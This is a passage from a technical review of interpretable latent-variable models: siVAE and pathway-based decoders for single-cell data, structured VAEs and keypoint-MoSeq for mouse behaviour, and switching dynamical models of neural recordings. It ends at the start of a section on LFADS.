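Choi, Li and Quon (2023), in *siVAE*, leave the decoder nonlinear and fully connected. They give each gene $f$ a latent vector $v_f$, just as each cell $c$ has a latent vector $z_c$. Two neural decoders transform these vectors into $\tilde{v}_f$ and $\tilde{z}_c$, and the predicted expression is the product of the results. An added interpretability term penalises the model when the product of the original vectors is also far from the data:

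$$x_{cf} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\tilde{v}_f^\top \tilde{z}_c,\ \sigma^2\big), \qquad \text{penalty: } \gamma \cdot \text{misfit}\big(x_{cf},\ v_f^\top z_c\big).$$

The entries of $v_f$ then serve as approximate loadings. With $\gamma = 0$ they need not be interpretable, and as $\gamma$ grows the model behaves more like a linear one. Choi and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.05$.

A test on 177,376 fetal liver cells of 40 types measured how much accuracy is lost to interpretability, by checking whether a cell's neighbours in the latent space were of the same type. siVAE was about as accurate as an ordinary VAE, and its interpretability term made only a small difference. LDVAE was significantly less accurate, but all the models had only two latent variables, a severe restriction for a linear decoder, which would normally have ten or more. In another comparison, with 64 latent variables, each method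 had to find the 20 genes most closely related to a given gene. LDVAE's choices explained 77.2% of that gene's variation, compared with about 80% for most of the other methods.

Choi and colleagues applied DeepLIFT, a general method for tracing a network's outputs back to its inputs, to the decoder, and the results had a correlation of 0.98 with the approximate loadings. Applying such methods to the encoder, or recognition network, gave substantially different results. Some researchers analyse the encoder because it is faster, but this explains the VAE's inference rather than its model of the cell.

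The main biological finding of Choi and colleagues concerns stem cells being turned into neurons. They trained a separate siVAE on each of 41 cell lines. Lines that produced neurons more efficiently had fewer links among their mitochondrial genes (a correlation of −0.59), although the average expression of these genes was unrelated to efficiency. This is more of a discovery than the haemoglobin genes were, but nobody intervened on the cells to test it. It is also little evidence for the value of the interpretability term. The analysis began by using how well siVAE reconstructs each gene to measure how many other genes that gene is linked to, and this measure still worked well with the term switched off.

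### Replacing real pathways with random ones

If the pathway names in a masked model matter, a network built from real pathways should predict better than one with the same number of connections to randomly chosen genes. *Sparsity is All You Need* (2025), the broadest test of this, compares several published pathway networks with randomised copies and finds that the copies predict just as well. It attributes the benefit of pathways to sparsity, since a network with fewer connections is less prone to overfitting. The two kinds of network also rank genes similarly by importance, so an analyst could get much the same list of genes from a network with randomised pathways.

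*Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects* reports the same for the genetics of inflammatory bowel disease. Connections from the pathway database KEGG did no better than an equal number of random ones, possibly because only a third of the genes in the data could be linked to any KEGG pathway.

Other experiments point the other way:

- *Graph Structured Neural Networks for Perturbation Biology* reports that a network predicting how cells respond to interventions performed 24% better on average with the true biological graph than with a randomised one (95% confidence interval 11% to 40%). Even the randomised version beat several standard networks.
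- *netSmooth* uses known protein interactions to fill in missing counts in single-cell data. Shuffling the gene names in 20 copies of the interaction network, while keeping its shape, made the resulting clusters of cells worse.
- In August 2026, *Knowledge-guided learning with curated prior genetic biomarkers for robust model interpretation* reported that replacing known cancer genes with random ones usually made survival predictions worse. The differences were small. For liver cancer, one model's concordance index, the share of patient pairs it ranks correctly, fell from 0.653 to 0.638.

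The results conflict partly because the experiments randomised different things. The cancer study randomised which genes the model treated as important, and known cancer genes would be expected to help predict survival. Shuffling the connections between genes is a stricter test of a pathway label. Real connections seem to help most when the task depends on them, as when a drug's effect spreads from one protein to the next, and least when a network only has to classify patients from many redundant signals.

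Most of these models were trained to predict an outcome instead of reconstructing a cell, and none of them is VEGA or expiMap. The outcome-prediction results still undermine one argument for masked decoders, that good performance confirms the biology. A variable named after a pathway may still track it, but the evidence has to come from something like the *MKI67* comparison.

### Retraining from a new seed

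As with topic models, the names given to a model's parts also have to fit after the model is retrained. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* describes retraining P-NET, a network wired according to Reactome that predicts whether prostate cancer has spread, 50 times from different random starting weights. Networks with similar accuracy can assign different importance to the same pathway. When several inputs carry the same information, the starting weights influence which of them the network relies on. The published model is one possible result of this training, and there is no more reason to think it is right than any of the 50 retrained ones.

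The nearest evidence for VEGA comes from Seninge and colleagues' tests on unseen cells. They left one type of treated cell out of training, then compared the 50 pathways that differed most between treated and untreated cells with the top 50 from a model trained on all the cells. On average, 72% of the pathways were the same. When they applied a trained model to untreated cells from a different study, 67% of the top pathways for each cell type agreed. The strongest signals, such as interferon, are fairly stable under this sort of change. A biologist interested in a lower-ranked pathway would have good reason to retrain the model a few times before relying on it.

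*PAUSE* tests a ranking of pathways directly. It replaces a pathway's latent values with their average and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes, then trains new models using only the top-ranked pathways. These tests show whether the model relies on a variable, but a variable with the wrong name could pass them just as easily.

### Benchmarks and current use

Penalties that push latent variables to be independent gave disappointing results on images, and they do worse on single-cell data. In a June 2026 benchmark, *GAHIB* measures how well clusters in the latent space match known groups of cells. A plain VAE scored 0.647, InfoVAE, which pushes less strongly for independence, scored 0.649, and TC-VAE, which strongly penalises dependence, scored 0.404. *GAHIB* suggests that this is because gene programs are naturally correlated, since the same regulators control several of them.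 This favours methods like the sparse VAE, which restrict how latent variables act on genes but let the variables be correlated.

It remains unclear when networks whose connections are based on biological pathways are worth using. Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025), who include developers of P-NET, write in *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance* that the kinds of data these networks need to do well "remain poorly understood". They built simulations to study the question.

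Biologists use both named and unnamed latent variables. *A systematic characterization of fibroblast subtypes and heterogeneity*, from November 2025, applies VEGA with 50 gene sets to 157,984 connective-tissue cells and also computes a conventional enrichment score for the same gene sets. *A single-cell cytokine dictionary of human peripheral blood*, published a month later, uses a newer VAE called DRVI, which has a deep decoder and no pathway lists. DRVI ranks the genes for each latent variable after training. Of the 256 latent variables, 147 were active, and the researchers kept as gene programs the 133 with at least one gene that scored highly enough on DRVI's measure of interpretability. Biologists can look up that gene, but they have to name the program themselves.

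## Models of mouse behaviour: the structured variational autoencoder

Neuroscientists want to measure how a drug or a mutation changes a mouse's sequence of actions, such as darting, rearing, turning and grooming. A graphical model can describe the order and length of these actions in a few readable numbers, but no simple formula links the actions to video. A VAE can generate video frames, but its usual prior treats each frame as unrelated to the one before. *Composing graphical models with neural networks for structured representations and fast inference* (Johnson, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2016) combined the two in the structured variational autoencoder (SVAE). The SVAE puts the readable structure in the prior and leaves the decoder free, whereas VEGA and the sparse VAE restrict the decoder.

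Their smallest example uses points that form a spiral. A mixture of Gaussians, the standard graphical model for finding clusters, cannot follow the curved arms, so it misses the natural groups. A neural decoder with a Gaussian prior fits the density of the points well but has no clusters. Passing a mixture of Gaussians through a neural decoder gives discrete clusters with curved shapes.

### A library of movements

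The mouse model has two layers of latent variables, with $z_n$ for the action in frame $n$ and $x_n$ for the pose:

$$p(z_n = k \mid z_{n-1} = j) = \pi_{jk}, \qquad p(x_n \mid x_{n-1}, z_n = k) = \mathcal{N}\big(A_k x_{n-1},\ B_k B_k^\top\big), \qquad p(y_n \mid x_n) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(x_n), \Sigma(x_n)\big).$$

The discrete state $z_n$ is a number from 1 to 30, and row $j$ of the table $\pi$ gives the probability that each state follows state $j$. Each state $k$ has its own matrix $A_k$, which moves the ten-dimensional pose $x_n$ forward by one frame, and its own matrix $B_k$, which sets the amount of Gaussian noise. A neural network then turns the pose into a depth image $y_n$, in which each pixel records a distance from the camera. The first two equations form a switching linear dynamical system, which neuroscientists also fit to recordings of neurons.

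The table $\pi$ is easy to read. If a state has a probability of 0.9 of continuing into the next frame, it lasts an average of ten frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames per second. The table also shows which actions tend to follow which. The matrices $A$ are harder to read because the pose coordinates have no fixed meaning. Replacing $x$ with $Tx$, for any invertible matrix $T$, turns $A$ into $TAT^{-1}$, and the decoder can undo the change of coordinates. This can change every entry of $A$ but not its eigenvalues, which describe the speed of the movement. An eigenvalue of 0.9 means that a displacement along its eigenvector halves in about 6.6 frames. The SVAE therefore reduces the identifiability problem of ordinary VAEs but does not remove it.

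The readable part of the model is the smaller part. With 30 states and ten pose variables, the table and the matrices hold about 6,900 numbers. A decoder with two hidden layers of 200 units, the size that Johnson and colleagues used, has about 223,000 parameters just to produce the average 30-by-30 image for a given pose. Nobody can read these parameters, yet they determine what each pose looks like. The 30 states also have no names, so a biologist has to watch the video to learn that state 12, for example, is rearing.

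### From video frames to a posterior

Inference is easiest to follow with a single state, and so a single matrix $A$. Zhao and Linderman (2023), in *Revisiting Structured Variational Autoencoders*, write this version as

$$p(x_1) = \mathcal{N}(\mu_1, Q_1), \qquad p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}(A x_{t-1}, Q), \qquad p(y_t \mid x_t) = \mathcal{N}(f(x_t), R),$$

where $f$ is the decoder network. Message passing would give the exact posterior if $f$ were linear, but not with a neural $f$.

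In an ordinary VAE, the recognition network would output the whole posterior. The SVAE's recognition network has a smaller job. It takes one frame and outputs a mean $m_t$ and a covariance $V_t$, which define a Gaussian potential, $\psi_t(x_t) = \mathcal{N}(x_t; m_t, V_t)$. This potential stands in for the likelihood, so it summarises what that frame alone suggests about the pose. Multiplying the potentials by the prior gives

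$$q(x_{1:T}) \propto p(x_1) \prod_{t=2}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \psi_t(x_t).$$

Every factor is now Gaussian and the graph is a chain, so two sweeps of messages find $q$ exactly. The algorithm for this is the Kalman smoother. Its forward sweep first predicts the pose from the previous frame,

$$a_t = A\mu_{t-1}, \qquad P_t = A\Sigma_{t-1}A^\top + Q,$$

and then corrects the prediction with the potential:

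$$K_t = P_t(P_t + V_t)^{-1}, \qquad \mu_t = a_t + K_t(m_t - a_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (I - K_t)P_t.$$

The backward sweep lets later frames revise earlier ones:

$$J_t = \Sigma_t A^\top P_{t+1}^{-1}, \qquad \hat\mu_t = \mu_t + J_t(\hat\mu_{t+1} - A\mu_t), \qquad \hat\Sigma_t = \Sigma_t + J_t(\hat\Sigma_{t+1} - P_{t+1})J_t^\top.$$

If a one-dimensional pose has $A = 0.9$ and $Q = 0.19$, and the estimate for the previous frame has mean 1 and variance 0.2, then the predicted mean is 0.9 and the predicted variance is 0.352. If the new frame is clear, the recognition network might output a mean of 1.4 with variance 0.1. Then $K = 0.352/0.452 \approx 0.78$, and the estimate moves to 1.29. If bedding hides the mouse and the network outputs the same mean with variance 10, $K$ falls to 0.03 and the estimate is 0.92. In the clear case, the backward sweep also raises the estimate for the previous frame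 from 1 to 1.20.

These intermediate numbers are easier to interpret than an ordinary recognition network's output. The gain $K$ shows how much of an inferred pose comes from the image and how much from the model of movement. But nobody can see why the network put the mouse at 1.4. The inferred pose will also be wrong if the network gives a small variance for a misleading frame.

Training fits the dynamics, the decoder and the recognition network together by raising the ELBO, as in an ordinary VAE, using a whole sequence of poses drawn from $q$. The gradient passes from the decoder through the sampled poses and the smoother to the recognition network. A small change in $m_t$ is multiplied by $(I - K_{t+1})AK_t$ in the forward estimate for the next frame, and by longer products of the same kind in later frames. $A$ also receives gradients, because it appears in both the prior and the smoother.

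Switching makes the inference harder. With 30 possible states per frame, the exact posterior after ten frames is a mixture of $30^{10}$, or about 590 trillion, Gaussians. The algorithm instead treats the states and the poses as independent in the posterior and updates each in turn, given the current estimate of the other, until the estimates converge.

Yu, Soulat and colleagues (2022), in *Structured Recognition for Generative Models with Explaining Away*, identified another weakness in the 2016 SVAE. Its recognition networks output a separate potential for each latent variable, so the approximate posterior can contain only the dependencies already in the prior. Explaining away creates new dependencies in the true posterior, for instance between two latent variables that both brighten the same pixel. Yu and colleagues let the network output joint potentials and prove that the best bound this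 achieves is at least as tight as the SVAE's.

### Eight mice and no score

Johnson and colleagues fitted the SVAE to a 20-minute recording of each of eight mice from an earlier study of mouse behaviour, 288,000 frames in total. With a single state, the model produced images in which the mouse's posture changed smoothly across the latent space, and it could continue a video for a short time. With 30 states, it divided the video into brief actions, such as falling back from a rear.

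The evidence for these actions is a set of example frames. Johnson and colleagues did not compare the states with human labels, count how often a state's clips showed the same movement, or test whether a second training run would find the same states. The experiment shows that the method can run on real video and give plausible results, but not that the states are the mouse's own units of behaviour.

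Few people adopted the method. Zhao and Linderman attribute this mainly to the difficulty of sending gradients through a message-passing algorithm, and note that the original code could not use graphics processors. A more basic doubt was whether message passing was needed, since a large enough recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward, can output a posterior for the whole video without it. Many researchers therefore kept the structured prior but dropped the structured inference. Others also replaced the prior with a recurrent network, which removed the part of the model that people could interpret.

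### A swinging pendulum

By 2023 software could compute the gradients automatically, and Zhao and Linderman rebuilt the SVAE for linear dynamics. They also removed a bottleneck. The Kalman smoother seems to need one frame after another, but two successive steps of a linear Gaussian model combine into one step of the same form. If each step multiplies the pose by $A$, adds $b$ and adds noise with covariance $Q$, then step $i$ followed by step $j$ is

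$$(A_i, b_i, Q_i) \otimes (A_j, b_j, Q_j) = \big(A_jA_i,\ A_jb_i + b_j,\ A_jQ_iA_j^\top + Q_j\big).$$

A graphics processor can combine all neighbouring pairs of steps at once, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so ten rounds reduce 1,024 steps to one. On synthetic sequences, training was nearly ten times as fast as with recurrent recognition networks. A convolutional network was slightly faster still, but it can only use frames within a fixed window.

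Their first accuracy test used data from randomly generated linear systems, with 100 sequences of 200 frames for each setting. The SVAE consistently reached the highest ELBO, although the methods were close in most settings. This test favoured the SVAE because its prior had the same form as the process that generated the data. Still, one of the recurrent networks could also in principle represent the exact posterior, but it failed to learn to do so from this amount of data.

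The pendulum test was less favourable to the SVAE. The data were noisy 24-by-24-pixel videos of a pendulum that swung too widely for linear dynamics to describe its motion exactly. A single frame shows the pendulum's angle but not its angular velocity, so a model can reconstruct every frame without representing velocity. To prevent this, Zhao and Linderman hid a continuous stretch of up to 40% of each training sequence and required the model to reconstruct it. In the SVAE, hiding a frame means dropping its potential, which is the same as making $V_t$ infinite, and the smoother then relies on the dynamics. The recurrent models failed to learn accurately with this much masking from the start, so Zhao and Linderman trained them on complete videos for the first 10 to 100 passes through the data.

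Zhao and Linderman then used linear regression to predict the true angle and velocity from the latent variables. With two latent variables, no model's latent variables contained usable information about velocity. With three, the SVAE's latent variables explained almost all of the variance in velocity, while those of the two recurrent models still did not. The SVAE also gave a higher likelihood to the last 50 frames of a test video after seeing the first 50.

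The models had similar ELBOs, so fit alone would not have shown that only one of them represented velocity. But the regression used the true velocities, and comparable measurements would not be available for a mouse's intentions or even for most of its muscles. The regression also recovered velocity from a weighted sum of the three latent variables, so no single variable necessarily represents it. A physicist with only the trained model would still have to find the right combination.

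### Syllables from tracked body points

Laboratories that study mice mostly avoid the problem of decoding pixels. Motion Sequencing (MoSeq) compresses depth video with principal component analysis, a linear method, and fits a switching model to the result. The model's discrete states are called syllables. There is good evidence that the brain uses something like them. Activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, encodes syllables, and researchers can make a mouse perform a syllable more often by stimulating dopamine release whenever it occurs.

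Depth cameras are awkward to use, however, and other software can now find the nose, ears and points along the spine in ordinary video. MoSeq worked badly on these "keypoints". In *Keypoint-MoSeq*, Weinreb, Pearl and colleagues (2024) traced the failure to jitter. The tracked points jump about even when the mouse is still, by roughly as much as human labellers disagree about where a body part is, and MoSeq wrongly labelled the jumps as new actions. Smoothing the tracks also blurred the real transitions between actions.

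Their solution was a more detailed graphical model. The syllable governs how a low-dimensional pose $x_t$ changes, as in the SVAE, and the coordinates of the keypoints are roughly

$$y_t = v_t + R(h_t)\,(Cx_t + d) + \text{noise},$$

where $v_t$ is the mouse's location, $R(h_t)$ rotates the body to its heading, $d$ is the average pose and $C$ is a matrix. Each keypoint has its own noise level in each frame. If the tail suddenly jumps while everything else stays put, the model can attribute the jump to noise and keep the pose smooth.

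Keypoint-MoSeq still depends on a neural network to track the body, but that network outputs the positions of named body parts, which anyone can check against the video. Every later step is explicit. Compared with the SVAE, Keypoint-MoSeq discards whatever the image shows beyond the tracked points, but people can read its observation model.

Variational Animal Motion Embedding (VAME), described in *Identifying behavioral structure from deep variational embeddings of animal motion* (Luxem, Mocellin and colleagues, 2022), starts from the same kind of keypoints but uses a VAE. A recurrent encoder compresses each half-second window into 30 latent variables with a standard Gaussian prior. One recurrent decoder reconstructs the window and another predicts what comes next. After training, a hidden Markov model, which is a simple switching model, divides the latent space into motifs. Its states therefore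 have no influence on what the VAE learns, whereas in the SVAE the states and the VAE influence each other. Each motif is a region of a space whose axes have no fixed meaning, so an analyst has to look at decoded movements or video to see how the body moves in it.

VAME did well in its developers' own test. Three experts labelled 20,000 frames with five behaviours, and 16 of VAME's 50 motifs overlapped with the labels by over 90%, compared with five for the older MoSeq model. A hidden Markov model fitted directly to the keypoints did worse than VAME, so the VAE helped. MoSeq's weak result may be partly due to the jitter that Weinreb and colleagues later diagnosed. All three experts agreed on only 71.93% of the frames, which limits how much any comparison with human labels can prove.

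The ranking changed once keypoint-MoSeq existed. Weinreb and colleagues compared it with VAME and two other methods, and Mlost, Dawli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of unsupervised learning algorithms for the classification of behavior*, who had developed neither system, ran a separate comparison of four methods:

| Measure | Keypoint-MoSeq | VAME |
|---|---|---|
| Median duration of a state (Weinreb and colleagues) | about 400 ms | 33–100 ms (range for VAME and the two others) |
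| Median duration of a state (Mlost and colleagues) | 720 ms | 460 ms |
| Number of states (Mlost and colleagues) | 24, inferred from the data | 40, chosen by the user |
| States too rare to compare across three mice | 1 | 9 |
| Agreement with manual labels, among four methods | highest, level with B-SOiD | lowest |

The durations are weak evidence about which method is right, because keypoint-MoSeq users set its typical timescale with a "stickiness" parameter. Short motifs can also be meaningful. Some of VAME's motifs correspond to phases of a single stride, as do motifs that keypoint-MoSeq finds in flies at a short timescale. It splits the flies' fast walking into six motifs, which merge into two and then one as the timescale grows.

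Independent measurements are more convincing. Weinreb and colleagues put motion sensors on the heads of mice and found that sudden changes in acceleration and direction coincided more with keypoint-MoSeq's transitions than with those of VAME, B-SOiD (a method that clusters short stretches of movement) or MotionMapper (a similar method developed for flies). Dopamine in the striatum usually rose at the start of a keypoint-MoSeq syllable but was usually flat at the start of the other methods' states. For those methods, aligning the recordings to random moments within the state made little difference. All four methods described the general content of the movement equally well, so keypoint-MoSeq's advantage is mostly in timing.

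Mlost and colleagues also argue that VAME's motif labels do not carry over to new recordings, because its nonlinear latent space is specific to the data that trained it. Keypoint-MoSeq, by contrast, applies the same linear transformation to every new recording and can reuse its syllables. The criticism of VAME is probably a little too strong. According to Luxem and colleagues, a trained VAME model can handle recordings from the same set-up, although they recommend including new data in the training. The comparison may also have been unfair to VAME, because its developers filmed from below at 60 frames per second, while Mlost and colleagues filmed from above at 25.

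VAME can still be useful when nobody can interpret its latent space. In *Machine learning reveals prominent spontaneous behavioral changes and treatment efficacy*, Miller, Luxem and colleagues (2024) applied it to two mouse models of Alzheimer's disease and found that the disease changed how often mice used 8 of 30 motifs in one model and 17 of 30 in the other. In the second model, a mutation that reduces brain inflammation reversed nearly all the changes. They also replaced the hidden Markov model with k-means, a clustering method, because k-means motifs identified diseased mice slightly more often (93.8% against 90.6%). This is sensible for testing treatments, but it removed the last part of VAME with readable transition probabilities.

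### Naming a syllable

Keypoint-MoSeq numbers its syllables, and people name them by watching clips. Ritter, Shipley and colleagues (2025), in *Social context restructures behavioral syntax in mice*, did this unusually openly. They filmed 20 female mice alone and in pairs, and the model found 32 syllables that were common enough to analyse. Before looking at any other results, they watched 24 clips of each, chose a name to suit the majority, and recorded how many clips fitted. Some examples:

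| Name | Clips that fit, out of 24 | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Sniffing | 23 | 20 at the corners and edges of the box |
| Movement forward | 22 | usually at average speed |
| Dart forward | 20 | from a standstill |
| Rearing | 19 | mostly the end of the rear |
| Turn right, then move | 16 | 7 related to rearing |
| Unclear contraction | 8 | coming down from a rear |
| Unclear | none given | no clear behaviour |

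For the 30 syllables that have a count, an average of 77% of clips fit the name. Seven of the 32 names contain the word "unclear", and four syllables are called some version of "turn right, stationary". The model distinguishes these four, but their names don't show how they differ. *Unbiased quantification of persistent postural and motor deficits following spinal cord injury* (2026) likewise assigns four syllables to forward acceleration, three to turns and two to grooming.

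The 77% is probably somewhat generous, since Ritter and colleagues chose each name to fit the clips they then counted. A stricter check would have someone else apply the names to new clips. *DISSeCT* (Fayat, Sarraudy and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this with rats. An observer labelled clips of the most common keypoint-MoSeq syllables and could give nearly all of them a clear category, but the clips were less consistent with one another when the researchers drew them at random instead of choosing the most typical ones. Someone who names a syllable after its best examples will therefore overestimate how well the name fits the rest.

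Watching clips also doesn't show which behaviours the model has failed to separate. In the rats, keypoint-MoSeq had no distinct syllables for scratching, licking a hind paw or shaking like a wet dog. Fayat and colleagues found all three with their own method, DISSeCT, which uses a motion sensor on the head. The sensor took 300 readings a second, compared with 30 video frames, so keypoint-MoSeq may have missed these movements partly because they are fast. Both methods produced segments that people could name, but they agreed only weakly on how to divide the same behaviour (adjusted Rand index 0.19), so being easy to name is evidently not enough to make a set of states the right one.

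The states are most trustworthy when people already know what actions to expect. In *Conserved role of primary motor cortex in the control of prehension* (2026), mice and macaques reached for an object, and keypoint-MoSeq found five syllables. Two were very rare, and the other three matched reaching, grasping and withdrawing the hand. Social behaviour is more difficult. Ritter and colleagues found that the presence of another mouse changed the frequency of 8 of the 32 syllables, but no syllable or sequence of syllables corresponded to a particular social behaviour. In a different dataset, Weinreb and colleagues had found at least one syllable specific to each of mounting, investigation and attack.

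The names also depend on the particular model. Refitting keypoint-MoSeq from a different random start gives slightly different syllables, so Weinreb and colleagues provide a score for choosing the fit that agrees best with the others. The syllables also change with more detailed input. Turning was a single syllable when they tracked the body in two dimensions, but 3D tracking split it into three according to where the nose pointed. The timing of the transitions hardly changed, which suggests that the boundaries between actions are more reliable than the list of actions.

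### Learning the observation model from many datasets

Keypoint-MoSeq's observation model had to be designed by hand, while the SVAE's neural decoder is unreadable and a single dataset constrains it only loosely. *Meta-probabilistic Modeling* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) proposes learning the observation model from many related datasets at once. The datasets share a decoder, but each has its own latent structure, such as its cluster centres.

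Their illustration is another spiral. Each dataset starts as ordinary Gaussian clusters, and an unknown transformation then swirls the points:

$$(r, \varphi) \;\to\; (r,\ \varphi + \alpha r + \beta).$$

The same kind of swirl can scramble a VAE's latent space. One dataset is not enough to determine the transformation, because several combinations of clusters and swirl can produce the same points. If many datasets have different clusters but the same swirl, a wrong value of $\alpha$ that fits one of them is unlikely to fit the rest. Zhang and Wang recovered the original clusters up to the overall rotation $\beta$, which cannot be determined from any number of such datasets.

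The inference follows the SVAE's. A recognition network $g$ maps each data point into the latent space, and a simple potential replaces the neural likelihood, so the probability that point $x_j$ belongs to cluster $k$ is

$$q(z_j = k) \propto \exp\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_k - g(x_j)\|^2\big).$$

Each centre $\mu_k$ then moves to a weighted average of its points and of some prototypes that all the datasets share. After a few rounds of these updates, gradient descent adjusts the networks and the prototypes, and the process repeats.

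In the main experiment, each picture counts as a dataset and its pixels are the data points. The 10,000 pictures show three coloured shapes built from squares, and the model has to group the pixels into the three shapes and the background. These are the adjusted Rand indices, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Additive version | 0.965 | 0.019 |
| Slot Attention | 0.854 | 0.139 |
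| Gaussian mixture on the pixels | 0.774 | 0.005 |
| Mixture version | 0.529 | 0.032 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0.168 | 0.094 |

(Slot Attention is a neural network for finding objects, and Zhang and Wang show that it performs nearly the same updates.)

The additive version is very accurate and much more stable than Slot Attention, but it blends the decoded objects at each pixel using learned weights. In the mixture version, every pixel belongs to exactly one object. This version is closer to a classical graphical model and easier to explain, but it did worse than a plain Gaussian mixture because it tended to merge objects of similar colour or shape. Both versions also multiply one term of the ELBO by 0.01 to get better results, so neither maximises the bound that justifies the method.

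The shared prototypes were partly interpretable. Zhang and Wang found that the objects closest to each prototype formed groups with similar shapes, colours or positions, but people again had to look at examples to describe these groups.

On about 2,200 news articles, each treated as a separate dataset, the model's average topic coherence was −0.50 (higher is better). LDA scored −0.75, and FASTopic, the best of the other neural topic models, scored −0.46. Coherence is an unreliable guide to what people find meaningful. The topics within a single news article mostly reflected grammar, with one full of punctuation and another full of prepositions and grammatical articles. The topics shared across the whole collection made more sense.

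The method needs several datasets that share an observation process. A laboratory that films many mice with the same camera would seem to have such datasets, but Zhang and Wang tested the method only on pictures and text.

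## Models of activity in populations of neurons

Neuroscientists also fit models of this kind to the brain activity behind behaviour. Modern probes record spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which neurons signal, from hundreds of neurons at once. The spikes are counted in short time bins, and the model has to infer from these counts a few latent variables that summarise the state of the whole population, and the rule for how that state changes. Many neuroscientists expect this rule to reveal how the circuit computes. For example, a state that stays where an input has pushed it can hold a memory, and a state that drifts towards either of two resting points can produce a choice.

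One neuron reveals little on a single trial. If it fires 20 times a second, it produces an average of 0.4 spikes in a 20-millisecond bin, and under a Poisson distribution 67% of its bins are empty. Models therefore pool many neurons, usually in the form

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + f(z_t), \qquad y_t \sim \text{Poisson}\big(\exp g(z_t)\big).$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent state, $y_t$ contains the spike counts, $f$ is the dynamics, and $g$ is the readout, which serves as the decoder.

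The observed variables can themselves contain errors. Software assigns each recorded spike to a neuron, and Hurwitz, Kudryashova and colleagues (2021) report in *Building population models for large-scale neural recordings* that different programs agree surprisingly little. Errors in these assignments can make independent neurons look correlated, and a latent-variable model would attribute the correlation to a shared cause. Hurwitz and colleagues also point out that these models are most useful when a few variables summarise the activity, which may not be the case in the visual cortex.

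### Flow fields and fixed points

With two or three latent variables, a scientist can draw $f$ as a flow field, a map of arrows showing where the state goes next from each point. The most informative places are the fixed points, where $f(z^*) = 0$ and the state stays still. Close to a fixed point, the dynamics are approximately linear and are described by the eigenvalues of $J = I + \partial f/\partial z$. Nearby states return to the fixed point along directions whose eigenvalues have an absolute value below one, and move away along directions where it is above one. If the eigenvalues are complex, the states spiral. For example, with 20-millisecond bins, the pair $0.95\,e^{\pm 0.1i}$ describes a state that circles the fixed point once every 1.26 seconds while its distance from that point halves every 0.27 seconds.

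As in the mouse model, the eigenvalues don't depend on the choice of latent coordinates. At a fixed point, this is true even for a nonlinear change of coordinates, $z' = h(z)$, if $h$ is smooth and invertible. The point stays fixed, and its matrix becomes $HJH^{-1}$, where $H$ is the derivative of $h$ there. Neuroscientists can therefore learn from the eigenvalues even when they can't interpret the individual latent variables. However, this argument assumes that the model has as many latent variables as the system, because any extra ones add eigenvalues of their own.

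### Linear and switching models

The most readable model is linear. Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics*, give the version for spikes, the Poisson linear dynamical system:

$$z_{t+1} = Az_t + Bu_t + w_t, \qquad \mathbb{E}[y_t^i \mid z_t] = \exp\big([Cz_t + d]_i\big).$$

The vector $u_t$ is a known external input and $w_t$ is noise. The eigenvalues of $A$ give every timescale in the model. But without input, a linear system generally has only one fixed point, at zero. It can't have two separate stable states, so it can't represent a circuit that stores which of two events happened.

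The recurrent switching linear dynamical system (rSLDS) gets around this by using several linear rules:

$$z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(A_{s_t} z_{t-1} + b_{s_t},\ Q_{s_t}), \qquad p(s_t = j \mid s_{t-1}, z_{t-1}) \propto \exp\big(w_j^\top z_{t-1} + r_{s_{t-1},j}\big).$$

Here the next discrete state depends on the position of $z$ as well as on the current state, whereas in the switching model of mouse behaviour it depends only on the current state. Straight boundaries therefore divide the latent space into regions, each with its own rule, and a reader can study one region at a time. The fixed point of region $j$ is $(I - A_j)^{-1} b_j$, provided that this point lies inside the region.

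*Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Hu, Zoltowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two weaknesses of the rSLDS that affect its interpretation. Near a boundary, the model can flip back and forth between two rules, which creates oscillations that are not in the brain. The usual fitting methods also give a single estimate of the dynamics with no measure of uncertainty, so a scientist can't tell how far to trust a particular fixed point.

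Their alternative, the gpSLDS, treats $f$ itself as unknown and gives it a Gaussian process prior, which is a probability distribution over functions. A kernel states how closely the values of $f$ at two points should be related:

$$\kappa(z, z') = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \Big[(z - c_j)^\top M (z' - c_j) + \sigma_0^2\Big]\, \pi_j(z)\, \pi_j(z').$$

Alone, the part in square brackets would produce linear functions. The weight $\pi_j(z)$ measures how strongly $z$ belongs to region $j$ and changes smoothly across boundaries, so the dynamics are nearly linear inside each region and blend between regions. Fitting the model gives a posterior distribution for $f$ at every point, from which one can compute the probability that the state barely moves there.

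Hu and colleagues tested the gpSLDS on 50 simulated neurons driven by two systems that rotate in opposite directions and merge smoothly. It recovered the boundary and the fixed points better than the rSLDS. It also outperformed a Gaussian process with a standard, more flexible kernel, which put an extra fixed point in a region with no data. The stricter prior was easier to interpret and more accurate in this test, though these data suited it well.

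They then reanalysed recordings of 104 neurons in the hypothalamus of a mouse that met two intruders in turn. Earlier researchers had fitted an rSLDS to these data and found an approximate line attractor, a line of states where activity barely changes, which corresponded to aggression. The gpSLDS gave a high probability of slow dynamics in the same place. This makes it less likely that the line was an artifact of the rSLDS, but both analyses used the same recording, and Hu and colleagues chose two latent variables to make the result easy to plot. They also warn that their inference method tends to understate uncertainty. The memory it needs grows exponentially with the number of latent variables, so models with more than three are hard to fit.

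In a second application, monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, and on some trials the screen showed an extra 100-millisecond pulse of motion to the left or right. The model estimated the direction in which a pulse pushes the latent state, and positions along this direction separated the trials by the strength of the motion and by the monkey's choice. Because the experimenters controlled the pulses, they knew what this direction represented without having to interpret it.

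### Recurrent networks and neural differential equations

LFADS, short for latent factor analysis via dynamical systems, replaces the linear rules with a recurrent network. It is a VAE for sequences, which Sussillo, Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *LFADS*, define by these steps:

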